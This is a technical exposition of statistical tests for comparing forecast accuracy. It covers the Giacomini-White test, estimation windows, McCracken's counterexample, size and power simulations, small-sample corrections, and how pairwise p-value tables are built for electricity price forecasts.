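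This matters more the more the window grows. If it grows from 400 to 440 months, the variance in the example with $\mu=0$ falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0091, and the window is close to a rolling one. If it grows from 60 to 660 months, the variance falls from 0.067 to 0.006, and the early forecasts dominate the result.

A researcher who wants to keep an expanding window can use West's theory or, for nested models, Clark and McCracken's critical values, but both concern accuracy at the true parameter values. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) point out that the critical values for such tests can depend on whether the window is fixed, rolling or expanding. For accuracy with estimated parameters, McCracken cites a 2015 test by Clark and McCracken that allows expanding windows. Its null hypothesis is that two forecasts are equally accurate on average over the evaluation period. He also cites a 2017 manuscript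 by Timmermann and Zhu that extends the theory for the conditional null to expanding windows.

### Comparing methods instead of models

The Giacomini-White test can favour a misspecified model over a correct one because it includes estimation error in the comparison. If $\mu$ is 0.1 and the window is 25 periods, the test will favour the zero forecast once the evaluation period is long enough. West's test compares the models at the true mean, so it will favour the model that includes the mean.

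The two tests serve different purposes. An economist who wants to know whether the mean differs from zero needs the comparison at the true parameter values, though Giacomini and White cite Inoue and Kilian's argument that an ordinary full-sample test is better still, because splitting the sample wastes information. A forecaster with 25 observations, by contrast, is better off using zero as the forecast.

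The choice of estimator matters in the same way. A Bayesian forecaster might use a prior for $\mu$ with mean zero and variance 0.04. With 25 observations, the forecast is then half the sample average. If the true mean is 0.2, this adds 0.02 to the expected loss, half as much as either the zero forecast or the plain average. As the sample grows, the prior loses its influence and the two estimates converge to the same value. A test at the true parameter values therefore cannot distinguish the two estimators, but the Giacomini-White test can detect the advantage of shrinkage.

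The same model estimated with two window lengths also counts as two methods. Zhu and Timmermann note that the two forecasts may use different windows, and $m$ is the length of the longer one. If the mean never changes, the average of the last 100 outcomes has an expected loss of 1.01, against 1.04 for the average of the last 25. Twenty-five periods after the mean jumps by 1, the ranking is reversed. The short window then contains only new data, so its expected loss is again 1.04, but three quarters of the long window is still old data, which raises its expected loss to 1.57.

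A result for one window length may not hold for another. The zero forecast and the 25-period average tie at $\mu=0.2$, but a 75-period average would beat the zero forecast by about 0.027. Finding no significant difference with one window therefore does not show that the models are equally good.

Because of this sensitivity, a researcher who tries many window lengths and reports the most favourable result will reject a true null too often. One who picks a single arbitrary length may miss real predictive ability. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list studies with windows of 42 to 216 observations and note that researchers commonly report only one length. They compute the test over a range of lengths, take the largest or the average statistic, and adjust the critical values accordingly. They treat the window as a nuisance, whereas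 Giacomini and White treat it as part of what they compare. Inoue and Rossi's approach suits a claim that a predictor is useful in general, but a central bank that will forecast with ten-year windows needs the result for that length.

### Which data and estimators the theory allows

With a 60-month rolling window, the forecasts for months 100 and 200 share no data, so if distant periods are nearly independent, their loss differentials are too. A long evaluation period then contains many nearly independent stretches, and the average loss differential can be approximately normal even if the distribution differs between stretches.

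The formal condition is called mixing. In one version, the mixing coefficient $\alpha(k)$ measures the dependence between events up to period $t$ and events from period $t+k$ onwards. It is the largest possible gap between the probability that two such events both happen and the product of their separate probabilities, so it is zero if the two parts of the series are independent. The theorem requires this coefficient to shrink quickly as $k$ grows, and extreme values of the products $Z_{t+1}$ to be rare enough. The faster the coefficient shrinks, the fewer finite moments the products must have. Slightly more than three are enough if it falls faster than $1/k^3$, but slightly more than four are required if it falls only a little faster than $1/k^2$. The moment requirement could be restrictive for electricity prices with large spikes, especially when the test function includes the lagged differential,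 because the products then multiply one large differential by another.

Giacomini and White think that distributions in economics normally change over time. Statistical agencies redefine variables and lose or gain funding, governments change the rules of trade, and firms adopt new technology. The theory allows such changes but excludes unit roots, which make the effect of a shock permanent. It therefore doesn't cover a price level that behaves like a random walk, although it may cover that price level's rate of change.

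The theory places few restrictions on the estimator. The estimator does not have to converge to anything, so the forecasts can come from Bayesian or nonparametric methods, which Giacomini and White say West's theory excludes. The researcher may also give recent observations more weight, or change the window length from period to period, as long as it stays below a fixed maximum.

Exponential smoothing is a borderline case. It uses all past data but gives older observations ever smaller weights. If each weight is 0.94 times the next more recent one, observations more than 100 periods old have a combined weight of about 0.2%. The method does not strictly meet the condition, but its estimation error does not shrink to zero as data accumulate, and the distant past has almost no influence. Dropping everything older than 100 periods would satisfy the theorem's condition and barely change the forecasts.

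### McCracken's counterexample

Giacomini and White's published paper also allows the fixed scheme, which uses a single set of estimates throughout. The estimation sample is limited in size, but it falls further into the past as the forecasts continue. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, showed that this can invalidate the test of equal unconditional predictive ability. In his counterexample, the null hypothesis is true, yet the test statistic diverges with probability one. Coroneo and Iacone (2021), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, explain that the loss differentials in the example keep depending on the first observations because the estimation window is fixed and finite.

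McCracken's 2019 paper gives the algebra for the zero forecast and the sample average. Write $\bar y_R$ for the average of the first $R$ outcomes and $\bar\varepsilon_R$ for the average of their shocks, so that $\bar y_R=\mu+\bar\varepsilon_R$. The loss differential is

$$d_{t+1}=2\varepsilon_{t+1}\bar y_R+\big(\mu^2-\bar\varepsilon_R^2\big).$$

The expected value of $\bar\varepsilon_R^2$ is $1/R$, so if $\mu^2=1/R$, the expected differential is zero in every period and the null is true. But in any one data set, the term in brackets is a constant that depends on the first $R$ shocks, so making more forecasts does not average it out.

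With $R=25$ and $\mu=0.2$, the estimated mean is 0.3 if the first 25 shocks average 0.1. The constant is then 0.03, and the rest of the differential has a standard deviation of 0.6. With $P$ forecasts, the t-statistic is around $0.05\sqrt P$, or 1.6 for 1,000 forecasts and 5 for 10,000. If the first shocks average 0.3 instead, the constant is −0.05 and the statistic goes to minus infinity at the same rate as $P$ grows. The constant is zero only if the average shock is exactly 0.2 or −0.2, which has probability zero.

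The example also contradicts Diebold's claim that his test needs only a loss differential with a constant mean and constant covariances. Those conditions hold here, but any two differentials have a covariance of 0.0032, however far apart they are. The variance of their average is $0.32/P+0.0032$. The second term does not shrink as $P$ grows, and it makes up half of the total at 100 forecasts. The researcher cannot estimate it from a single sample, because the constant is the same throughout the sample.

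In McCracken's simulations of one-step forecasts with a fixed window of $R=25$, the nominal 5% test rejected the true null in 15% of samples with 25 forecasts, 39% with 175 and 70% with 1,000. With a rolling window of the same length, the rates were 7%, 4% and 3%. With a longer fixed window, over-rejection still grows with the number of forecasts, but more slowly. At $R=175$, the test rejected in 9% of samples with 25 forecasts and 34% with 1,000.

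McCracken suspects that Giacomini and White misapplied a lemma about mixing. The lemma covers functions of a limited number of recent observations, but the observations used under the fixed scheme, though limited in number, are not recent.

The counterexample does not affect the theory for rolling windows or overturn the conditional test under the fixed scheme. Equal conditional predictive ability requires the expected differential to be zero given everything known, including the first $R$ observations, so no constant is left over. McCracken constructs such a case by giving all later outcomes a mean of $\bar y_R/2$, halfway between the two forecasts. The conditional t-test then rejected in 5% to 7% of samples for one-step forecasts. Real data are unlikely to meet this condition, because the outcomes would have to depend on the forecaster's own estimate.

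Whether a rejection under the fixed scheme is false also depends on which claim it is taken to support. If the estimated mean is 0.3 and the true mean is 0.2, forecast 2 is better than a forecast of zero, because its error in the mean adds 0.01 to the expected loss, while the zero forecast's error adds 0.04. The rejection is therefore correct for a user who plans to keep that estimate. It is false only as a claim about the forecasting method, whose expected loss is an average over all the first samples that could have been drawn.

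### Retraining in practice

Whether a method meets the condition depends more on how far back the data used for a forecast can go than on how often the model is re-estimated.

| Practice | Oldest data behind a forecast | Limited window? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimate every day on the latest 730 days | 730 days old | Yes |
| Re-estimate every day on all past data | Start of the sample | No |
| Re-estimate every January on the latest three years | About four years old | Yes |
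| Estimate once and never retrain | First sample, which keeps getting older | No |
| Use a pretrained model without retraining it | Training data, which keep getting older | No |
| Average forecasts from 60-day and 730-day windows | 730 days old | Yes |

Yearly retraining meets the condition, but the test may still mislead if the evaluation period is short. Over two years, a researcher gets 730 daily forecasts but only two sets of parameter estimates. An unusually good or bad estimate affects a whole year of forecasts, much like the constant in McCracken's example. To judge the method, the researcher needs many retraining dates as well as many forecasts. The time since the last retraining is a sensible variable for the test function, because the forecaster knows it and a model may lose accuracy as it ages.

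A model that is never retrained falls under the fixed scheme. Researchers can still compare two such models by treating their parameters as given. If each forecast then depends only on a limited number of recent inputs, the loss differentials can satisfy the mixing condition. The test result applies to those two trained models and does not show that the same kind of model would win again if trained on a different sample.

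The same reasoning applies to pretrained models, whose developers estimate the parameters on a large collection of other data before anyone uses them for the series in question. The training data must also end before the first forecast. If they include the evaluation period, the parameters may already reflect the outcomes, and the forecasts are not out of sample. If a researcher adjusts a pretrained model on a rolling window, the window is limited again, but the result still depends on the original parameters.

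Many researchers also choose settings such as the size of a neural network once, and then re-estimate only its weights. They should report these settings as part of the method and choose them without using data from the evaluation period.

Averages over several windows are common in electricity price forecasting. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2020) describes two studies in which the best results came from averaging one model's forecasts over a few short windows of one to four months and a few long ones of about two years. These averages significantly outperformed even the single window that was best in hindsight. With equal weights, the limit is the length of the longest window. If the weights depend on recent losses, the limit must also cover the data used to make the forecasts that produced those losses. Weights based on all past losses violate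 the condition, and so does including even one forecast from an expanding window.

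## Whether the null hypothesis can hold, and how often the test errs

A rolling window gives the test statistic its chi-squared distribution, but it makes the null hypothesis of equal conditional predictive ability very hard to satisfy. Under squared loss, two different forecasts satisfy it only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them in every period.

### The average-of-forecasts condition

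Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two forecasts of $y_{t+1}$ made in period $t$. The squared-loss differential factors into two terms:

$$d_{t+1}=(y_{t+1}-f_1)^2-(y_{t+1}-f_2)^2=(f_1-f_2)(f_1+f_2-2y_{t+1}).$$

Only the outcome is still unknown in period $t$, so the conditional expectation is

$$E[d_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=(f_1-f_2)\big(f_1+f_2-2E[y_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]\big).$$

If the forecasts differ, this is zero only when

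$$E[y_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}.$$

If one bank forecasts inflation of 2% and another forecasts 3%, the null requires expected inflation, given everything known, to be exactly 2.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If the banks forecast 2.2% and 2.4% the next month, it must be exactly 2.3%. Giacomini and White already proved this condition in their 2003 draft and used it to generate artificial data. McCracken applies it to inflation forecasts from Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan, and finds it so unlikely to hold that testing it seems strange. The condition also cannot hold for every pair among three different forecasts.

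If the null is true, the average of the two forecasts is the best possible forecast under squared loss, and each forecast alone has an expected loss higher by $(f_1-f_2)^2/4$. For forecasts of 2% and 3%, the difference is 0.25. A researcher who believes the null should average the forecasts instead of picking one. Under absolute loss, the average is also the best forecast if the null is true and the outcome is normally distributed given the information set.

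### Why rolling estimation conflicts with the condition

Zhu and Timmermann argue that forecasts with estimated parameters cannot normally satisfy this condition. For example, in the previous section's comparison of a zero forecast with a 25-period average, $\bar y_t$, the null requires the expected outcome to be $\bar y_t/2$, which changes every period, but the expected outcome is always the constant mean $\mu$.

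Write $\bar\varepsilon_t$ for the average shock in the window, which is the estimation error in forecast 2. The conditional expected differential is then

$$E[d_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=\mu^2-\bar\varepsilon_t^2 .$$

At $\mu=0.2$, the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, so the unconditional null is true. The conditional null is false because the expected loss difference given the estimate is 0.04 when the estimate is exactly right and −0.05 when it is 0.3 too high.

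The same problem arises in regressions. The condition requires the expected outcome to depend on past estimation errors, but the economy normally doesn't depend on which window a forecaster chose. Zhu and Timmermann prove that the null fails when a regression on a constant and one predictor is compared with a regression on the constant alone, even if the coefficients make the two equally accurate on average.

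For some pairs of forecasts, the null can fail even without estimation error. Suppose the expected outcome is $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$. One forecaster knows $\beta_1$ and predicts $\beta_1x_1$, and the other knows $\beta_2$ and predicts $\beta_2x_2$. The average of their forecasts is half the expected outcome, so the null holds only if the expected outcome is zero.

A more general argument uses the fact that forecasts from an $m$-period window, and therefore their average, depend only on the last $m$ observations. If the null is true, the expected outcome must also depend only on those observations. Zhu and Timmermann point out that this excludes many common models, including moving-average models, in which past shocks affect the current outcome directly.

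This argument proves that the null is false, but the null may still be nearly true. Suppose each outcome is a new shock plus half the previous shock. The best forecast is half the latest shock, and a forecaster has to work out that shock from all past outcomes, with weights that halve with each step back. The first observation outside a 25-period window has a weight of about 0.000000015, so ignoring it makes no practical difference. Estimation error is usually the more important reason that the null fails.

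### A process in which the null holds

Six months after Zhu and Timmermann's paper, McCracken constructed an example in which the conditional null is true. He again compares a forecast of zero with the average of the last $R$ outcomes, but lets the outcome follow

$$y_{t+1}=\tfrac12\,\bar y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

With $R=25$, each of the last 25 outcomes has a coefficient of 0.02, and older outcomes have coefficients of zero. The expected outcome is halfway between zero and $\bar y_t$, as the condition requires. Substituting the process into the loss differential gives $d_{t+1}=2\bar y_t\varepsilon_{t+1}$, which has an expected value of zero whatever $\bar y_t$ is.

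The example refutes the statement in Zhu and Timmermann's abstract that the null cannot be valid under rolling estimation. It is consistent with their argument about memory, because the expected outcome depends only on the observations in the window. The process has to be very specific, since the null is false if the forecaster uses 24 or 26 periods instead of 25. McCracken considers such a process very unlikely in economic data, and he did not find an example for a broader class of regression models.

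Other simulations use similar devices. Giacomini and White made two forecasts from actual US inflation data and created an artificial outcome equal to the average of the two forecasts plus noise. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, made the true regression coefficient depend on the data in the forecaster's window, so that the two methods would be equally accurate in each period.

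### Does it matter that the null is false?

One defence of the test is that exact null hypotheses are seldom true, but researchers still test them to find out whether the data clearly depart from them. Even the hypothesis that two methods have the same average loss is almost never exactly true. In the example with a constant mean and 25-period windows, it would require $\mu$ to be exactly 0.2 or −0.2.

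The departure from the null can be small. At $\mu=0.2$, the best prediction of the loss differential explains only about 1% of its variance, and that prediction requires knowing the true mean. A forecaster would therefore lose little by treating the two methods as equally accurate in every period. If theory already implies that the null is false, though, a small p-value adds little by itself. The useful information is which variables predict the differential, in which direction and by how much.

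Another defence is that the test checks only the moment conditions for the chosen variables, and these can hold even if the full conditional null is false. In the same example, let the test function contain a constant and $\bar y_t$. The differential and its product with $\bar y_t$ both have a mean of zero, so both moment conditions hold, although the conditional expectation of the differential changes every period.

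A simulation in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) happens to illustrate this. One forecast contains a random error that is new each period, and the other has a constant bias. The information set includes the random error, so someone who knew the error could predict which forecast would do better. But the test function contains only a constant and the latest outcome, neither of which helps predict this. The test rejected at close to the nominal 5% rate with 50, 100 and 500 forecasts.

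This defence has a drawback, because the usual variance formula relies on the full null. In Hoga and Dimitriadis's simulation, the products are uncorrelated over time because the forecast errors are new each period. With rolling averages, the products are correlated because two successive 25-period windows share 24 observations. In the example with $\mu=0.2$, the differential has a mean square of 0.323 but a long-run variance of only 0.220. A test with just a constant and no lags therefore divides by too large a standard error, and in large samples it rejects about 2% of the time instead of 5%.

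Zhu and Timmermann mistakenly leave out a factor of three when calculating a fourth moment in their formula for this variance ratio, and conclude that the ratio approaches one half as the window grows. With normal shocks, it approaches two thirds. For the skewed shocks in one of their simulations, the corrected formula predicts a rejection rate of 3.5%, which matches the simulation, while theirs predicts 2.0%.

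A researcher who wants to test only the chosen moment conditions should therefore use a long-run variance, even for one-step forecasts. The same applies to a null based on a smaller information set, because if that set leaves out past differentials, the null no longer implies that the products are uncorrelated. Two methods can satisfy such a null, for example by being equally accurate given the season, even if the average-of-forecasts condition fails in some periods.

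### How often the test rejects a true null

Giacomini and White simulated the one-step test with a constant and the lagged differential as the test function. They used windows of 36 to 360 months, three levels of noise and 10,000 samples for each combination. At the nominal 10% level, the test rejected a true null in 8.8% to 9.9% of samples.

McCracken's simulations cover smaller samples and longer horizons. He generated 5,000 samples for each setting from the process described above and its multi-step versions, and ran the test at the 5% level. The t-test uses only a constant, and the Wald test adds the lagged differential. These are the rejection rates with a 75-period window, when the null is true:

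| Number of forecasts | t-test, 1 step ahead | Wald test, 1 step ahead | t-test, 12 steps ahead | Wald test, 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6% | 11% | 17% | 40% |
| 75 | 5% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 125 | 5% | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| 175 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 8% |

For one-step forecasts, the t-test is accurate even in small samples, and the Wald test is close to accurate with 125 or more forecasts. Twelve-step forecasts are much harder to compare. With 25 of them, the lagged differential is available for only 13. Because the researcher has to estimate two means and a long-run covariance matrix from those 13 observations, a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence.

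The Wald test's correction for heteroskedasticity is also necessary here, because the size of the differential, $2\bar y_t\varepsilon_{t+1}$, depends on the slowly changing $\bar y_t$. Without this correction, McCracken found rejection rates of 16% to 19% even in samples of 1,000 forecasts, so more data does not solve the problem.

Zhu and Timmermann examined tests of equal average accuracy that use the one-step formula, without lags. They compared a rolling average with a forecast of zero and chose the mean so that both had the same expected loss. The shocks had a long left tail, with large negative values more common than large positive ones. The table gives rejection rates at the nominal 5% level from 10,000 samples, with a three-period window and 100 forecasts. Skewness measures the asymmetry of the shocks and is zero for a normal distribution.

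| Skewness of the shocks | One-step formula without lags | Diebold-Mariano test with Newey-West weights | t-test on two half-samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| −6.2 | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| −33.5 | 53% | 46% | 12% |

The high rates come from crashes, each of which moves the loss differential in the same direction for several periods. The true mean is positive, so the rolling average is usually positive too, and a very negative outcome gives it a larger loss than the zero forecast. The crash then enters the rolling average and makes its next three forecasts too low. The differentials are therefore positively correlated, and a formula without lags understates the variance of their mean.

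More data helps the one-step formula very little. With 20,000 forecasts and the most skewed shocks, it still rejected in 42% of samples, and the Diebold-Mariano test rejected in 23%. But the skewness of those shocks, −33.5, is extreme, and a three-period window is far shorter than most researchers use. With the least skewed shocks and a 30-period window, the one-step formula rejected in 4% of samples with 100 forecasts.

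The conditional null is false in all of these simulations, so a rejection is an error only if the researcher takes it as evidence of a difference in average accuracy. This mistake is easy to make because a test with only a constant looks like a test of the average.

Zhu and Timmermann also calculated how often the test errs in large samples when the estimation window expands. They used pure noise as the outcome and compared the average of all past outcomes with a forecast of $1/\sqrt t$, which has the same expected loss. If forecasting starts after 5% of the sample, a test with the usual critical value of 1.96 rejects 25% of the time. The rate is 16% if forecasting starts halfway through, and 6% if it starts after 95% of the sample, when the window barely grows.

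### How often it detects a false null

Giacomini and White found good power when the last differential predicts the next one. They set the expected differential to a fraction $\rho$ of the last one and used samples of 368 months, including the estimation window. At the 10% level, the test rejected in more than half the samples once $\rho$ reached a value between 0.15 and 0.2. These conditions favoured the test because its test function contained the last differential, the variable that predicted the next one. Power would be lower at the more usual 5% level.

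McCracken found much lower power in a less favourable setting. He made the null false by giving the forecaster a different window from the one in the process that generated the data. For one-step forecasts, neither the t-test nor the Wald test rejected in more than 20% of samples with 175 or fewer forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, the Wald test rejected in 5% to 67% of samples, depending on the two windows.

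The highest rate came from a process with a 175-period window and a forecaster who used only 25 periods. The zero forecast's average advantage there is about 0.03 per period, compared with an unavoidable squared error of 1. The standard deviation of the loss differential is about 0.4, so the expected t-statistic is roughly 1 with 175 forecasts and 2.5 with 1,000. The test has low power in this case because the difference is small and the losses are noisy. That would be a problem for a bank that values a 3% reduction in squared error, because the test would probably not detect one even with 15 years of monthly forecasts.

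Including a relevant variable in the test can greatly increase the rejection rate. In another of McCracken's designs, shocks last for three periods, and the forecaster makes one-step forecasts with a 25-period window. With 75 forecasts, the Wald test rejected in 78% of samples and the t-test in 13%. Because the shocks last, each loss differential helps predict the next, which the Wald test can use. McCracken attributes this gain to forecast horizons longer than the one in the process, but his tables show it for shorter horizons.

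When the test has low power, a confidence interval for the mean loss differential is more informative than a large p-value, because it shows how large a difference is consistent with the data.

### Remedies for small samples

Using a long-run variance corrects the main error in Zhu and Timmermann's simulations, but researchers have to estimate that variance. With few forecasts, the estimate is noisy and often too low. The usual critical value of 1.96 does not account for that noise, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis too often.

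Fixed-smoothing methods raise the critical value instead. In one version, called fixed-$b$, the researcher chooses a bandwidth $M$ and computes $b=M/P$, the bandwidth as a share of the number of forecasts. Conventional theory assumes that this share goes to zero as the sample grows, so that the variance estimate becomes exact. Fixed-$b$ theory keeps the share constant, and the remaining noise in the variance estimate becomes part of the distribution of the test statistic. For Newey-West weights, the critical value of a two-sided 5% test is approximately

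$$1.96+2.97\,b+0.42\,b^2-0.53\,b^3 .$$

The critical value is 2.08 with 128 forecasts and a bandwidth of 5, and 2.64 with 40 forecasts and a bandwidth of 9, as in the survey comparison in the first section. A larger bandwidth captures more autocorrelation but makes the variance estimate noisier, so differences are harder to detect.

Coroneo and Iacone prove that these methods remain valid in Giacomini and White's setting, with estimated parameters and a limited window. They simulated 40 forecasts from 50-period windows and 120 forecasts from 150-period windows, with increasingly autocorrelated errors. At the highest autocorrelation, 0.8, a nominal 5% test without lags rejected a true null in 13% of the larger samples. Fixed-smoothing tests rejected a true null close to 5% of the time throughout and lost very little power in the larger samples. A bootstrap that resampled blocks of neighbouring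 differentials was also accurate.

The correction can overturn published conclusions. Coroneo and Iacone compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US unemployment with a forecast of no change, for the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. Without lags, the statistic was 2.83, apparently clear evidence that the survey was better. But neighbouring differentials had a correlation of 0.67, and with a bandwidth of 6 the statistic fell to 1.81, well below the fixed-$b$ critical value of 2.41. The survey may still have been more accurate, but 40 quarters of such persistent differences are not enough to show it.

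Subsample t-tests avoid estimating the long-run variance. The researcher divides the evaluation period into $K$ consecutive blocks, computes the mean differential in each and runs an ordinary t-test on the $K$ means, with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. If the blocks are long enough, their means are nearly independent, even if neighbouring differentials are not. Zhu and Timmermann prove that this works for rolling-window forecasts if the loss differential is stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change over time.

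Their simulations used only two blocks, which gave the accurate rejection rates in the last column of the table above. However, the 5% critical value with one degree of freedom is 12.7, so the test can reject only if the two halves have mean differentials of the same sign and the larger is no more than about 1.17 times the smaller. Even a real and lasting difference will often fail to meet this condition. With five blocks, the critical value is 2.78 and the test is more likely to detect a difference, but each block is shorter and its mean is more likely to be correlated with the next one.

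ForeComp, an R package that Shin and Schor released in 2026, includes conventional, fixed-smoothing and block-based tests. It can plot the results over a range of bandwidths, with the estimated size error and loss of power at each. In their 40-quarter comparison of output growth forecasts, the fixed-$b$ test rejected only at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3. The block test with five blocks gave a statistic of 2.15 and did not reject. When the methods disagree in a short sample, Shin and Schor recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing results.

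ForeComp tests equal average accuracy, so it does not replace the joint Wald test. A researcher could still use it to check one moment condition at a time by supplying the loss differential multiplied by a known variable. For joint tests of long-horizon forecasts, it is safest to keep the test function small and simulate the rejection rate for a sample of the same length.

### Outcomes measured with error

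Sometimes researchers never observe the outcome exactly. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years, and nobody directly observes the volatility of a share price. In these cases, researchers compare the forecasts with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true outcome.

Squared loss has a useful property here. Suppose the proxy is $\hat y_{t+1}=y_{t+1}+\eta_{t+1}$, and the measurement error $\eta_{t+1}$ has an expected value of zero given the information set. From the factorised loss differential,

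$$\hat d_{t+1}=d_{t+1}-2(f_1-f_2)\,\eta_{t+1}.$$

The added term has an expected value of zero, so the null for the proxy is the same as the null for the true outcome. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that only the Bregman family of loss functions has this property in general. This family includes squared loss and is suitable only for forecasts of the mean. If the measurement error is predictable, for example because first estimates of GDP are usually too low in recoveries, even squared loss can give a misleading result.

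Absolute loss does not have this property. In one simulation, Hoga and Dimitriadis gave two forecasts equal expected absolute loss for the true outcome. Adding measurement error with half the outcome's variance changed the expected differential from zero to 0.005. This bias is small, and they used 5,000 to 20,000 forecasts to show its effect. But it does not shrink as the sample grows, so the test rejects the true null more often in larger samples. Quantile forecasts evaluated against a noisy proxy have the same problem.

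Even with squared loss, a noisy proxy reduces power. Suppose a share's daily returns have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and two forecasts of that variance are 1 and 1.4. The squared return is a valid proxy because its expected value is the variance. The loss differential has an expected value of −0.16 and, if returns are normal, a standard deviation of 1.13. A test of the average differential would need about 390 days of data to detect the difference in 80% of samples.

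Realized variance is the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day. With 78 five-minute returns and constant volatility during the day, its noise variance is 1/78 that of the squared daily return. The standard deviation of the differential falls to 0.13, and a few weeks of data would be enough. The improvement is smaller in real markets because volatility changes during the day and trading frictions distort returns over very short intervals.

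Hoga and Dimitriadis found a similar pattern with US GDP growth from 1985 to 2019. They compared forecasts of the same quarter's growth made one, two and four quarters ahead, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and from Federal Reserve staff. Forecasts made later should be better because they use more information. In all 12 comparisons, the p-value was smaller with the latest revised GDP figures than with the first release. Revised figures are suitable for measuring the losses but not for use in the test function.

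## How a pairwise p-value table is built

Comparing $k$ forecasting methods involves $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is 10 for five methods and 45 for ten. Researchers often arrange the p-values in a square with one row and one column per method, so each pair has two cells, one on each side of the diagonal.

### Giacomini and White's own tables

In the 2003 draft of their paper, Giacomini and White compared five ways of forecasting eight US macroeconomic series. Two were simple benchmarks, a random walk and an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past. The other three used 145 further series as predictors. They were Bayesian shrinkage, diffusion indexes (which condense the predictors into a few common factors) and sequential selection (which drops predictors that fail significance tests). Five methods form ten pairs, and comparing each pair on eight series, at three horizons and under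 two loss functions, took 480 tests.

Each entry in Giacomini and White's tables gives a p-value and, below it in parentheses, the proportion of periods in which the two-step decision rule would have picked the column's method over the row's. A plus sign marks a rejection at the 10% level with a proportion above one half, and a minus sign marks one with a proportion below one half. The draft's explanation that a minus sign means the rule picks the column's method "more often" is a mistake, since a proportion below one half means less often.

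Unlike the p-value, the proportion shows which method the rule favors. Swapping the two methods leaves the p-value unchanged but turns a proportion of 0.8 into 0.2, so the entries on one side of the table's diagonal contain all the information. The proportion is the share of periods in which the rule would pick the column's method, so at 0.6 it would pick the row's method in two periods out of five.

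However, the proportion shows only how often the rule chose each method, not how large the predicted loss differences were. For one-month forecasts of industrial production, the rule chose the autoregression over sequential selection in the vast majority of months, and shrinkage over the autoregression in every month. The predicted loss differences were several orders of magnitude larger in the first comparison, even though both proportions were high. The rule also used coefficients estimated from the whole evaluation period, which forecasters did not have at the time.

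### Choosing the rows and the test period

Lago and colleagues built a larger set of tables for their benchmark of electricity price forecasts, published in *Applied Energy* in 2021. The models are no longer new, but the paper describes how the tables were built in enough detail to follow each step. The benchmark has ten forecasts for each of five markets: the Nordic countries, Belgium, France, Germany, and PJM in the eastern United States. Four forecasts come from LEAR, a linear regression with many inputs and a penalty that sets some coefficients to zero, each estimated on a different rolling window (56, 84, 1,092 or 1,456 days). Four come from deep neural networks. The last two are ensembles, one averaging the four LEAR forecasts and the other the four network forecasts.

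A researcher must first decide what each row stands for. Lago and colleagues produced their four neural networks by running the same procedure for choosing settings and inputs four times, each from a different random starting point. In the Nordic market, the networks' mean absolute errors ranged from 1.72 to 1.95 euros per megawatt-hour, while those of the four LEAR models, with windows from eight weeks to four years, ranged only from 1.95 to 1.99. The results in a table with a single row for "the neural network" would have depended heavily on which run the researcher used.

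All the forecasts must also cover the same periods. The Nordic test period ran for 728 days, from 27 December 2016 to 24 December 2018. If one method had no forecasts for a month of price spikes, its average loss would look better because that month was missing. Most software drops the missing days when it subtracts one loss series from another. That makes each pair comparable, but cells in the same table may then refer to different periods.

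When some forecasts are missing, the simplest solution is to keep only the days for which every method has a forecast. Otherwise the researcher should report the number of days for each pair, which macroforecast returns with each test result. Gaps can also make the lagged loss differential wrong, because the previous row may no longer be the previous day.

Lago and colleagues recommend a test period of at least a year. Many of the studies they reviewed used four weeks, one from each season. Researchers can choose weeks that favor a method, for example by avoiding price spikes, and even randomly chosen weeks may not represent their seasons. A short sample can also miss rare events, such as several power plants closing for maintenance at once.

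### Choosing the loss

Lago and colleagues used absolute errors because the cost of buying electricity rises in proportion to its price. They acknowledge an objection to this choice. LEAR minimises squared errors when it estimates its coefficients, while the networks minimise absolute errors, so a comparison by absolute loss suits the networks better. Their reply is partly that the results under squared loss are qualitatively the same. Their own figures for the two ensembles show otherwise in two markets:

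| Market | Mean absolute error, networks | Mean absolute error, LEAR | Root mean squared error, networks | Root mean squared error, LEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic | 1.667 | 1.738 | 3.333 | 3.362 |
| PJM | 2.779 | 3.013 | 4.637 | 5.127 |
| Belgium | 5.821 | 6.140 | 16.127 | 15.974 |
| France | 3.910 | 3.980 | 11.738 | 10.676 |
| Germany | 3.441 | 3.609 | 5.997 | 6.508 |

The network ensemble has the lower mean absolute error in every market, but the LEAR ensemble has the lower root mean squared error in Belgium and France. In France, its root mean squared error is 9% lower. In a table based on squared losses, the LEAR ensemble would therefore have the lower average loss in those two markets.

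The benchmark needs a separate table for each market. Absolute errors in Belgium are more than three times as large as in the Nordic market, so the Belgian results would dominate a combined average.

### Reducing each day to one number

The electricity auction sets all 24 hourly prices for a day at once, around midday on the day before. A forecaster therefore produces 24 forecasts from the same information set and later has 24 errors. Lago and colleagues add up their absolute values, so the loss differential for day $t$ is

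$$d_t=\sum_{h=1}^{24}\big(|e_{1,t,h}|-|e_{2,t,h}|\big),$$

where $e_{1,t,h}$ and $e_{2,t,h}$ are the two methods' errors for hour $h$. Using the mean of the 24 absolute errors instead of their sum would give the same p-value, because it only changes the units.

The Nordic differentials should be tested as a daily series, not as one long series of 17,472 hours. Tuesday's prices are known on Monday, so Tuesday's differential is in the information set when bids for Wednesday close on Tuesday, and it can go into the test function. In an hourly series, the previous differential for the hour starting at 3 a.m. would be the one for 2 a.m. on the same day, which the forecaster doesn't know when making the forecasts.

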